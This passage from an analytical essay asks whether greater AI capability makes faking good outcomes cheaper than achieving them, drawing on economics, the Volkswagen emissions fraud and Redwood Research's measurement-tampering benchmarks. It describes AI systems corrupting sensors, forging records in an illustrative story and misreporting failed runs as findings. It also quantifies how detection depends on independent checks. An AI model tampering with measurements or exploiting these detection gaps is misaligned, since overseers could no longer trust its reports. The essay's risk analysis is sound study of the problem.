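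Based on the cost formulas, one way to discourage faking is to raise q or L. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead propose making the verdict worth less, so there is less to gain from a fake or a narrow success. They also consider giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and restricting what else workers may do when their performance is hard to measure. Limiting an AI system's access is a restriction of this kind.

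A fixed wage is harder to apply to AI, because a system learns nothing from a reward that never varies. The closest equivalent is probably a language model that already follows instructions fairly well before reinforcement learning begins. Like the contractor, it will do some useful work without extra reward, and light training might disrupt this tendency less than heavy training.

### When can a scoring rule reward honest work?

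Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, studied cheating more directly. In their model, an evaluator sees only scores, which people can raise through real work or cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out exactly when the evaluator can still combine the scores so that real work is people's best choice.

In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy the homework from the internet, or study. Suppose that an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only one of the scores counted, the student would gain more from an hour of cheating or copying than from an hour of studying. But if both count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points, while an hour of cheating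 or copying adds only 3.

The general condition for this classroom compares how long the student would need to replace an hour of study. Cheating takes 2/3 of an hour to match the effect on the test, and copying takes another 2/3 to match the effect on the homework. That comes to 80 minutes, so studying is the quicker way to get both scores. In symbols, the teacher can get the student to spend all the time studying if and only if

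(study's effect on test ÷ cheating's effect on test) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1.

Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can match an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, which leaves 12 minutes to raise the scores further. Changing the weights can't make studying the better choice, because the dishonest student does better on both scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that no other grading scheme can either, as long as a higher score never lowers the grade. They also proved that if any such scheme can make studying the best choice, a weighted sum can too, and they gave an efficient method for finding the weights.

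Whether faking becomes the better choice for the student depends only on the ratios between the speeds of studying, cheating and copying. If a more capable student did all three twice as fast, nothing would change. Faking becomes more attractive when cheating speeds up more than studying does. In the classroom example, if cheating earns more than 4 points an hour, the teacher can no longer make studying the better choice.

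A third score can make studying faster than cheating if the student has to cheat on it separately. At 5 points an hour, cheating would take 72 minutes to match an hour of study on all three scores. But if the student could break into the gradebook and raise every score by 3 points an hour, matching an hour of study would take 40 minutes, no matter how many scores there were. Several measurements help only if a single trick can't corrupt all of them, so access is especially important for AI systems that can reach many records at once.

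Kleinberg and Raghavan left out punishment, so the cheater in their model loses nothing by being caught. They also assumed that the evaluator knows exactly how effort turns into scores and that the agent responds perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxed some of these assumptions by studying agents who may not fully understand the scoring rule. But hiding the rule is not a reliable defense, because people can learn about it by watching which decisions it produces, as Kleinberg and Raghavan pointed out.

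### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a human case in which most of these quantities can be roughly identified. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. American rules from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s allowed diesel cars to emit 1.25 grams of NOx per mile. The limit for the later Volkswagen Jetta was 0.07 grams, about 18 times stricter, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*. The agency cautions that differences between the two programs make a simple comparison difficult.

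In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing an engine for the stricter rules and realized that they could not meet the NOx standard with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017). *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* (Thiruvengadam, 2019) suggests that this was because the company wanted to sell diesels for under $35,000, avoid warranty problems, and spare owners from refilling urea, a fluid that some cars use to remove NOx. These requirements are roughly the B in the formula, the part of the cost that the engineers could not reduce by thinking harder.

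Volkswagen faked its emissions results mostly with software. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using published driving patterns. The software recognized these patterns and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. This was tampering, even though nobody touched the laboratory's instruments and they measured the cars' test emissions correctly.

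The fake also appeared to damage the cars. Parts began to fail around 2012, and the engineers suspected that the test mode was putting extra stress on the exhaust system. By 2014 they had changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. They also made the software use the angle of the steering wheel to recognize a test. The company told customers and regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions.

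Road tests that the software had not been built to recognize exposed the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, hired a team at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drive them around California. It hoped to show European legislators that low NOx emissions were achievable. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one car exceeded the standard by 15 to 35 times on the road and another by 5 to 20 times. Both were Volkswagens, and both had met the standard in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW X5, was at or below the standard except on hilly rural roads, where it exceeded it about tenfold. So a diesel, at least in a larger car, could be mostly clean in ordinary driving.

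Thiruvengadam reported that the project award was about $69,000. But the road tests only started the discovery, because testing three cars can't prove that a company is cheating, and the university team never found the software. Regulators ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months blaming technical problems. Volkswagen engineers admitted the cheating to California's regulator in September 2015.

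Euronews (2025) put Volkswagen's fines and compensation at more than €33 billion. The main American settlements and penalties listed by the U.S. Department of Justice add up to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 for each car sold there, close to the price Volkswagen had been trying to stay under. If honest compliance would have added $1,000 to the cost of a car (an invented figure), cheating would have been worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught was below about 3%. The executives either thought the chance was tiny or failed to imagine the size of the loss. Even so, Thiruvengadam noted in 2019 that Volkswagen was still the world's second-largest carmaker.

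The case fits the formulas well, but Volkswagen's engineers did not start cheating because they had become more capable. Stricter rules had made honest success more expensive, while faking it stayed cheap. The case is therefore good evidence that the relative costs of faking and complying matter, but it does not show how AI capability changes them. It also shows how a regulator can shift the balance back toward complying. A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for cheating software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. One of the later settlements required Volkswagen to test cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the cheating.

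### Official growth and the lights at night

Governments calculate their own economic growth and look better when it is high. Satellites offer a rough check, because places usually get brighter at night as their economies grow. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) found that for countries with poor national accounts, the best estimate of growth gives roughly equal weight to the official figure and the growth predicted from the lights.

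*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used the same idea to look for exaggeration. It compared how much growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) governments report for a given increase in light. Autocracies report more than democracies do for the same increase, even after allowing for many other differences between the countries. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a government would report 2% growth as 2.7%.

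The lights can't show that anybody falsified a particular figure. An autocracy's economy might grow in ways that produce less light, for example through different industries. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), found that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanization and electrification could not explain the gap. The gap was also larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid, a pattern that is hard to explain innocently.

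Exaggeration also depends on whether outsiders can check the figures. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez said autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that outsiders can verify, such as international trade. A trading partner keeps its own records of the same shipments. These governments mostly inflate figures for public investment and government consumption, which have no such outside check.

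This is probably the best support for the detection term among the human cases, because the same governments seem to behave differently on figures with different values of q. The years of low growth also fit the formulas, because an honest good figure is hard to achieve in those years, and so do elections, because they raise the value of the verdict.

Democratic governments overstate growth too. Chan and colleagues, who also used night lights, found that these overstatements came before increases in the governments' popularity. An overstatement of around 1% went with an increase of about 0.5% in the share of voters intending to support the incumbent. If democratic figures are also inflated, Martinez's comparison with democracies may understate how much autocracies exaggerate.

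Honest reporting can also carry a penalty, which the formulas leave out. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of Martinez's work, reports that the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the findings were unsatisfactory. With an evaluator like that, a true but disappointing report may be the worst option for the person making it. In AI training, raters can make a milder form of the same mistake by marking down a system for admitting that it failed.

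An independent measurement is safest while nobody has much reason to corrupt it. Night lights and road tests had this advantage because governments weren't rewarded for looking bright from space, and Volkswagen had built its software around the laboratory test. Both measurements could lose it. If officials started earning promotions for brighter cities, for example, some would presumably install extra lights. Night lights might still remain useful, because lighting a whole country is much harder than editing a spreadsheet.

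### Would smarter agents be worse agents?

Human cases show that people fake results when they benefit from it, but they don't show that smarter people do it more. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson made this point against Christiano. He suggested that losses grow in proportion to the activity, and he reviewed what economists know about agents who let down the people they work for. The problem gets worse when more of what the agent knows and does is hidden, when it is harder to tell good results from luck, and when agents can easily coordinate with one another. Hanson did not find greater intelligence among these factors. Models in this literature usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the losses still tend to be modest.

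Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It isn't obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable agents, and Hanson suspected the child would be better off. He argued that anyone who thinks AI will be radically different has to explain why.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson gave the fullest reply in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They searched the literature, asked specialists, and found only two papers in which the principal, the one who delegates the work, reasons less well than the agent. Economists have little reason to study that situation, because in many of their problems the agent is the weaker party, such as an individual signing a contract with a large firm. The results also depend heavily on the details of each model, so a modest loss in one setting is weak evidence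 about the loss in another.

Most of the models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson pointed out that this assumption rules out one of the main worries about AI, that a system will find a harmful option nobody thought of. A few economists have modeled principals who are unaware of some options. In one such paper, a worker can raise short-term performance at the expense of the employer's future, and the employer doesn't know this is possible. The worker does it and the employer loses, which follows almost directly from the paper's assumptions.

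In the cost formulas, a perfectly rational agent has unlimited k, so thinking costs nothing, producing costs B and faking costs qL. A model with enforceable contracts and a principal who knows all the agent's options largely assumes that q and L are not negligible. Perfect agents behave tolerably in such a model partly because somebody can hold them to account. Hanson is right that the literature doesn't support the idea that intelligence alone makes agents worse. But few of its models include a case where intelligence also lowers q, so it can't reassure anyone about that case.

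In a comment under the reply, one reader called this too hasty. The reader argued that real employers are constantly unaware of things their workers could do, so economists would have had good reason to model such unawareness if it explained many real failures. Carlier and Davidson's side answered that the economists they had spoken to didn't expect to learn much from such models. The reader replied that supply and demand is also a simple model and is still useful.

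Enforcement is a separate weakness. Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that people can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful future AI. Carlier and Davidson agreed that this would matter if AI became far more powerful than those institutions. But they thought contracts could still work while AI systems were about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforced the contracts. They also expected people to stop using AI agents they couldn't hold to a contract. That seems optimistic if the agents are good at faking, because users would have to notice the problem first.

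Carlier and Davidson did not think that Christiano's story needed unusually large losses, and he confirmed this when they asked him. AI systems could take an ordinary agent's share and gradually use it to gain influence. Economists measure how much an agent takes, but they can say much less about what it does with the proceeds. Christiano's reply answers Hanson's charge that the story requires an economic anomaly, but it doesn't show that faking good outcomes gets cheaper relative to producing them.

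Carlier and Davidson thought AI might make agency problems better or worse. Agents would take more if smarter systems were harder to monitor or did more complex work. But competition could reduce what agents take, because copying an AI system is far easier than training another skilled worker. They had originally written that agents would inevitably take something extra, but weakened this to a possibility after Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, questioned whether agents could do so if they had to compete for the work.

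*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined several of the behaviors that AI researchers now describe under new names, including agents covertly pursuing their own goals. Competition among advisers may be the best protection for Hanson's young monarch, since each adviser has a reason to expose the others. AI advisers that are copies of one model may not compete in this way. They may share the same blind spots and find it unusually easy to coordinate, which is one of the conditions Hanson listed as making agents harder to control.

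## How far does greater intelligence lower the cost of real improvement?

Faking good outcomes can become easier than producing them only if producing them continues to take a lot of resources, which the physical difficulty of the work is supposed to ensure. The obvious objection is that a more capable AI would also build faster, run better experiments and waste less. Both sides can cite results from 2026, though mostly in different fields.

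### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a project takes 100 days. Design, analysis and paperwork take 60 of them, and physical work and waiting take the other 40. An AI system that thinks ten times as fast as the people it replaces finishes its part in 6 days, so the project takes 46. At a hundred times the speed, the project takes 40.6 days. Even unlimited intelligence can't get the project below 40 days, so it can be at most 2.5 times as fast as before.

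Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors do nothing for the parts of a program that have to run in sequence. If a fraction f of the work is fixed and the rest goes s times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

| Fixed share of the project | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
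| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The limit of 2.5 holds only while physical work and waiting take 40 days. Halving that time would double the limit to 5. The reason to shorten it also grows as thinking gets faster, because once thinking takes only 6 days out of 46, physical work and waiting make up 87% of the project. Most of the disagreement below is about how far a very capable AI could shrink that part.

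The law applies to one project at a time. Even with unlimited intelligence, a two-year drug trial can't be finished in a month, but an AI might design a hundred good drugs that hospitals could test at the same time. No single drug would arrive sooner, but patients would get far more drugs.

A short deadline can also make honest success impossible, whereas in the cost formulas waiting only adds to the total. If the evaluator of the 100-day project wants results after 30 days, no amount of intelligence can deliver them honestly, though faking them may still be possible.

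### Five limits on intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, tried to work out how much of this delay would survive very powerful AI. He imagined millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for instance, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei asked the same question about extra intelligence and listed five things that could hold it back:

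- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take a fixed time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a brilliant forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, including legal requirements for clinical trials and an unwillingness to change their habits.
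- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

Some of these limits constrain a faker much less. Someone falsifying a trial result doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or collect data from real patients. Someone with the right access could edit last year's weather forecasts to match what happened, even though nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead. Amodei also assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect laws and avoid harming people, which rules out shortcuts that a less scrupulous system might take.

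He expects most of the limits to loosen. AI might develop laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, build better instruments, or help reform how regulators run trials. AI would therefore run into bottlenecks at first and gradually get around them, except where physical laws are the obstacle. In the cost formulas, the physical cost would fall as capability rises, but with a lag.

He guesses that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace. He thinks a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive most of that progress, and that talent limits how many are made. The same few researchers often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that it could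 edit genes in general. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

This is suggestive, but hindsight probably makes it look stronger than it is. Because everybody now knows CRISPR worked, it looks like an idea that only needed a clever person to notice it. Nobody keeps a list of the equally promising bacterial oddities that would have wasted a decade. Amodei himself is very skeptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time. Arithmetic supports his skepticism, since a single chain of experiments can run a hundred times faster only if the part that can't be sped up takes 1% of the original time or less.

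Some of the methods that speed up real improvement also create new opportunities to fake it, which complicates the objection that AI makes real improvement easier. For example, a drug against aging could take decades to test, so Amodei thinks the field may most need reliable biomarkers, which are measurable signs of how far a body has aged. He specifies that they should be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. A biomarker saves time by replacing the outcome with an early sign of it, but a drug might improve everybody's blood tests without helping anyone live longer.

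### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change than Amodei does, mainly because people and institutions take time to change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four things that discussions of AI often conflate. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. Diffusion can require firms to reorganize and societies to change their norms and laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

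Prospect summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast as decades, not months, for AI to transform most fields. It cites self-driving cars, which have taken far longer than expected because so many unusual situations come up on the road, and hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often fail in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one sepsis tool whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Nobody had set out to deceive anyone, but the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew, and it looked much better in the developer's own tests than in hospitals. Narayanan says more generally, in slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluating a model doesn't reveal whether a product is useful.

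Slow adoption is one reason real improvement remains difficult. Even a perfect sepsis tool saves no lives until nurses trust its alarms and hospitals have staff to respond. Engineering can do little about this, although a better tool should be easier to trust.

But slow adoption also limits faking, because an AI system that a hospital hasn't connected to anything can't alter the hospital's records. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that benefits and risks both arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They think many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems. If they are right, the physical premise will hold for a long time, but widespread faking doesn't follow from it, because institutions would decide slowly how much access to grant.

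Their forecast is weakest for work that people can hand to AI without reorganizing anything. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with one by a paid professional. When the index launched, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, about twice the score of the company's earlier Opus 4.8. It still failed on more than four projects out of five, but greater capability was clearly and quickly making honest work cheaper.

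### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar disputed the physical premise in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They argued that AI would eventually do the physical work as well, in three stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that, with current physical technology, the robots and factories could together make a copy of themselves about once a year. Finally, molecular-scale machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence for this last stage is much thinner, since it relies on analogies with living cells and on how costs have fallen in other industries.

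AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure for robot factories using the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. It estimates that a fully automated economy would need roughly a year to produce another set of everything it uses. Physical output now takes a few decades to double. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for output doubling every week, and the limits that natural resources would set.

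However, IMD, a Swiss business school, points out that robots are difficult to build, break easily and cost a lot to maintain. Even a reasonably priced one might cost $20,000, about as much as a car, and cars took decades to become common. The comparison is fair for the next few years, but less convincing for a later period in which robots make robots, because cars can't make other cars. Still, IMD's observations about hardware call into question AI Frontiers' assumption that the machinery is relatively easy to build once AI can do the thinking.

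Even if the robot industry doubled every year, it would take ten years to grow from a thousandth of the size it needs to be. Thinking would be cheap during those years but construction would not, so the physical premise would be strongest just after AI overtakes people at desk work.

Robots also shorten some delays more than others. Suppose the project's 40 fixed days consist of 30 days of construction and 10 days of waiting for something to grow. If robots do the construction ten times as fast, the fixed part drops to 13 days, and the maximum speedup from unlimited intelligence rises from 2.5 times to 7.7 times. Even if construction took no time, the 10 days of growth would limit the speedup to 10 times. More robots can't make a mouse age faster, though a better understanding of biology might reduce the need for experiments on mice.

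### Proofs and algorithms

Mathematics has almost no physical bottleneck, and AI has very quickly made real success there much easier to achieve. In May 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in a blog post, *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. In July an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, announced that Claude had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

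In August an internal OpenAI model solved another ten significant problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, as Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026). One was about how the chances of winning a game using quantum effects change when players play many rounds at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalled spending a couple of years of graduate school on that problem.

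On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, again with a version in Lean. Aaronson covered it in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The result implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving problems with no known fast method. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that making random choices doesn't let computers with very little memory solve any more problems.

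The clearest case came in November, when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Linford (2026) reported in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* that a draft of the proof in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. The Lean version passed the checker within hours. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of a Lean file is the theorem they wanted, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

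The physical premise fails for work like this. Greater capability has made true proofs easier to produce, and sounding more convincing doesn't help a false proof pass the checker.

When a mathematical result comes without a formal proof, the time people need to check it becomes the bottleneck. On November 23 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. Their algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in a passage that Aaronson discussed in a post that month. The three researchers still had to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

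Even with a better algorithm, people still have to build the network. Otakar Borůvka devised the first known method for this problem in 1926, while helping to plan an electricity grid in Moravia. Crews then had to put up the cables, and a faster calculation wouldn't have saved them much time.

### Enzymes, proteins and patients

Biology combines a lot of searching, which AI does well, with experiments that can't be hurried. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. People might have taken much longer to find this candidate. But in early October nobody yet knew what the system does, as CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. More searching may suggest an answer, but somebody has to make the enzymes and watch them work to find out.

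The controversy was about credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. Nobody disputes that the enzyme system exists, so this isn't a faked outcome. But if people steered the search toward a promising area, the figure of 21 hours of computing leaves out some of the thinking behind the discovery, which would make it weaker evidence that AI reduces the work research takes.

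OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped to design, about 11%, attached to their targets (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). The model could presumably have proposed a million designs for little more money, but a laboratory had to make and test each of the 322, including the 287 that failed. A better model would lower this laboratory cost by proposing fewer designs that fail. Attaching to a target is also an early step in developing a medicine, and most molecules that do so never become one.

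Clinical trials are usually the longest part of turning a molecule into a medicine. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but he thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so only a huge study can show whether it is worth taking. By a common rule of thumb, a simple trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, where d is the size of the effect compared with the normal variation between patients. Each group needs 400 patients if d is 0.2, but only 25 if d is 0.8.

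An AI system that invented a drug four times as effective would also make the trial needed to test it about sixteen times smaller. This strongly supports the objection that greater capability reduces the physical work needed for real improvement. COVID vaccines, which worked very well, were approved in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects future drugs to take about a year from start to finish. Very large effects are easy to see early, but rare or delayed side effects don't become easier to detect when a drug works better.

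Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is among the best-documented examples of AI-led drug design. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that the work from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug took roughly 18 months. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) describes a Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, which gave 71 people the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 milliliters more on average than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less.

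That is encouraging for such a small trial, which was designed mainly to test safety. But lung capacity after 12 weeks is a proxy for what patients care about, such as how long they live and whether they can climb the stairs. A drug like this normally needs a larger and longer trial before regulators approve it. AI may have cut years from the laboratory work, but this stage of testing has hardly changed.

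### An ordinary week at the office

AI still struggles with some jobs that people do entirely at a desk, where physical work can't be the obstacle. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards that Epoch sets for its employees.

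Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warned that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the jobs. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

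One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to faking. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. There is no sign that it meant to mislead anyone, but it had produced a false result that looked like a discovery, with no extra effort, and someone had to know the setup well to notice the error.

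*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November that included newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

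These tasks involve no construction or patients, so something else must be the obstacle. The most likely explanation is Christiano's from 2019, that training works best where success is quick and easy to measure. Nobody has a formula for a clear chart or an interesting research question. If he is right, hard-to-measure work can remain hard for AI to do well even when it requires few physical resources, though perhaps not for long. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

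### Which kinds of success stay expensive

A program can check proofs and much software, and nobody has to build anything physical, so the premise that physical difficulty holds back real improvement is false in those areas. Physical difficulty also does little to explain why AI falls short at research, design or writing. Greater capability makes good work easier there too, at a pace that depends on whether anybody can define and recognize good work.

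The premise is strongest where people have to wait for bodies, ecosystems or societies to change. AI can shorten these waits with better drugs and experiments, but judging by early signs saves the most time, and early signs are easier to fake than the outcome itself. Adoption adds a further delay, which depends on what people will accept.

Construction, manufacturing and most other physical work fall in between. Their costs are now falling much more slowly than the cost of thinking, but this could reverse within a decade or two if robots start to build robots. Honest work might then become so cheap that even a modest risk of getting caught would outweigh the savings from faking it.

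Many real projects contain all of these. An AI system in charge of cutting crime can work out in an afternoon where assaults cluster. Repairing the street lights requires crews, or eventually robots. Finding out whether fewer people get hurt over the following winter means waiting until the winter ends.

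## How hard is it to tamper with measurements, and does capability make it easier?

A system can fake a fall in winter assaults by changing the reports people read, without waiting for the winter to end. The argument about faking rests on the assumption that this is easier than reducing assaults, and that it gets easier still as AI improves. Whether it gets easier depends on how many measurements there are, who controls them, and what the system can reach.

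### One sensor and many

The assumption that measurements are easy to tamper with is usually right when there is only one sensor, as it was for the thermostat that could warm only its own thermometer. Christiano's 2018 remark about sensor feeds relied on cases like this. Volkswagen's engineers had essentially one measurement to manipulate, until somebody tested the cars on the road.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examines the harder case in which an AI system has to corrupt several measurements at once. One of its datasets consists of short computer programs in which a robber may take a diamond out of a vault. Three measurements check the vault afterwards: the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest, and whether a printed description of the contents includes the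 word "Diamond". All three come out right if the diamond is still there, but each has to be faked separately if it is gone. In one example, a hard rock left in the vault passes the hardness test, while separate changes to the vault's code fake the shine and the description.

The real diamond passes every test without extra work. If someone added a fourth test, the diamond would pass that too, but faking a pass with the rock would require a new trick.

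For another dataset, Roger and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories about AI systems with profit targets. An auditor in each story can check the bank's website, phone the bank and review the transactions. In one story, an AI system has two months to make $5 billion, decides it can't, and starts forging the website and a network of transaction records. A phone call to the bank could still expose the fraud. Because the stories are invented, they can't show how hard such a fraud would be in practice, but they do illustrate how each additional check gives the AI more to fake.

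The city's crime figures are protected in the same way. Hospitals record injuries, insurers record burglaries, and the emergency line logs its calls. An AI system that relabels assaults in the police database leaves those records unchanged. Next year's figures must also follow plausibly from this year's. People who have been assaulted also know it, but personal experience exposes large lies much better than small ones. If assaults doubled while the official count halved, most residents would know somebody who had been hurt. Nobody would notice from experience that the true figure was 5% higher than the official one.

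### What each extra check adds

Each additional check makes a faker more likely to get caught. Suppose, for illustration, that a faker has an independent 10% chance on each check of making a slip that somebody notices. With n checks, the chance of getting caught is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. A more skillful faker might have only a 1% chance of slipping on each check. The last column of the table covers the case where all the checks run through one computer system, so one break-in is enough to fake them all.

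| Number of checks | Caught, 10% chance of a slip | Caught, 1% chance of a slip | Caught, all checks on one system (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 7 | 52% | 7% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 10% |
| 70 | 99.9% | 51% | 10% |

Seven independent checks give about the 50% chance of detection used earlier in the cost formulas. If a gain in capability makes slips ten times rarer, the city needs about ten times as many checks to keep the same chance of detection. It can get them by repeating the checks over time. Seven sensors that report monthly make 84 checks in a year, which would give even the skillful faker a 57% chance of getting caught, as long as each month is a new chance to slip.

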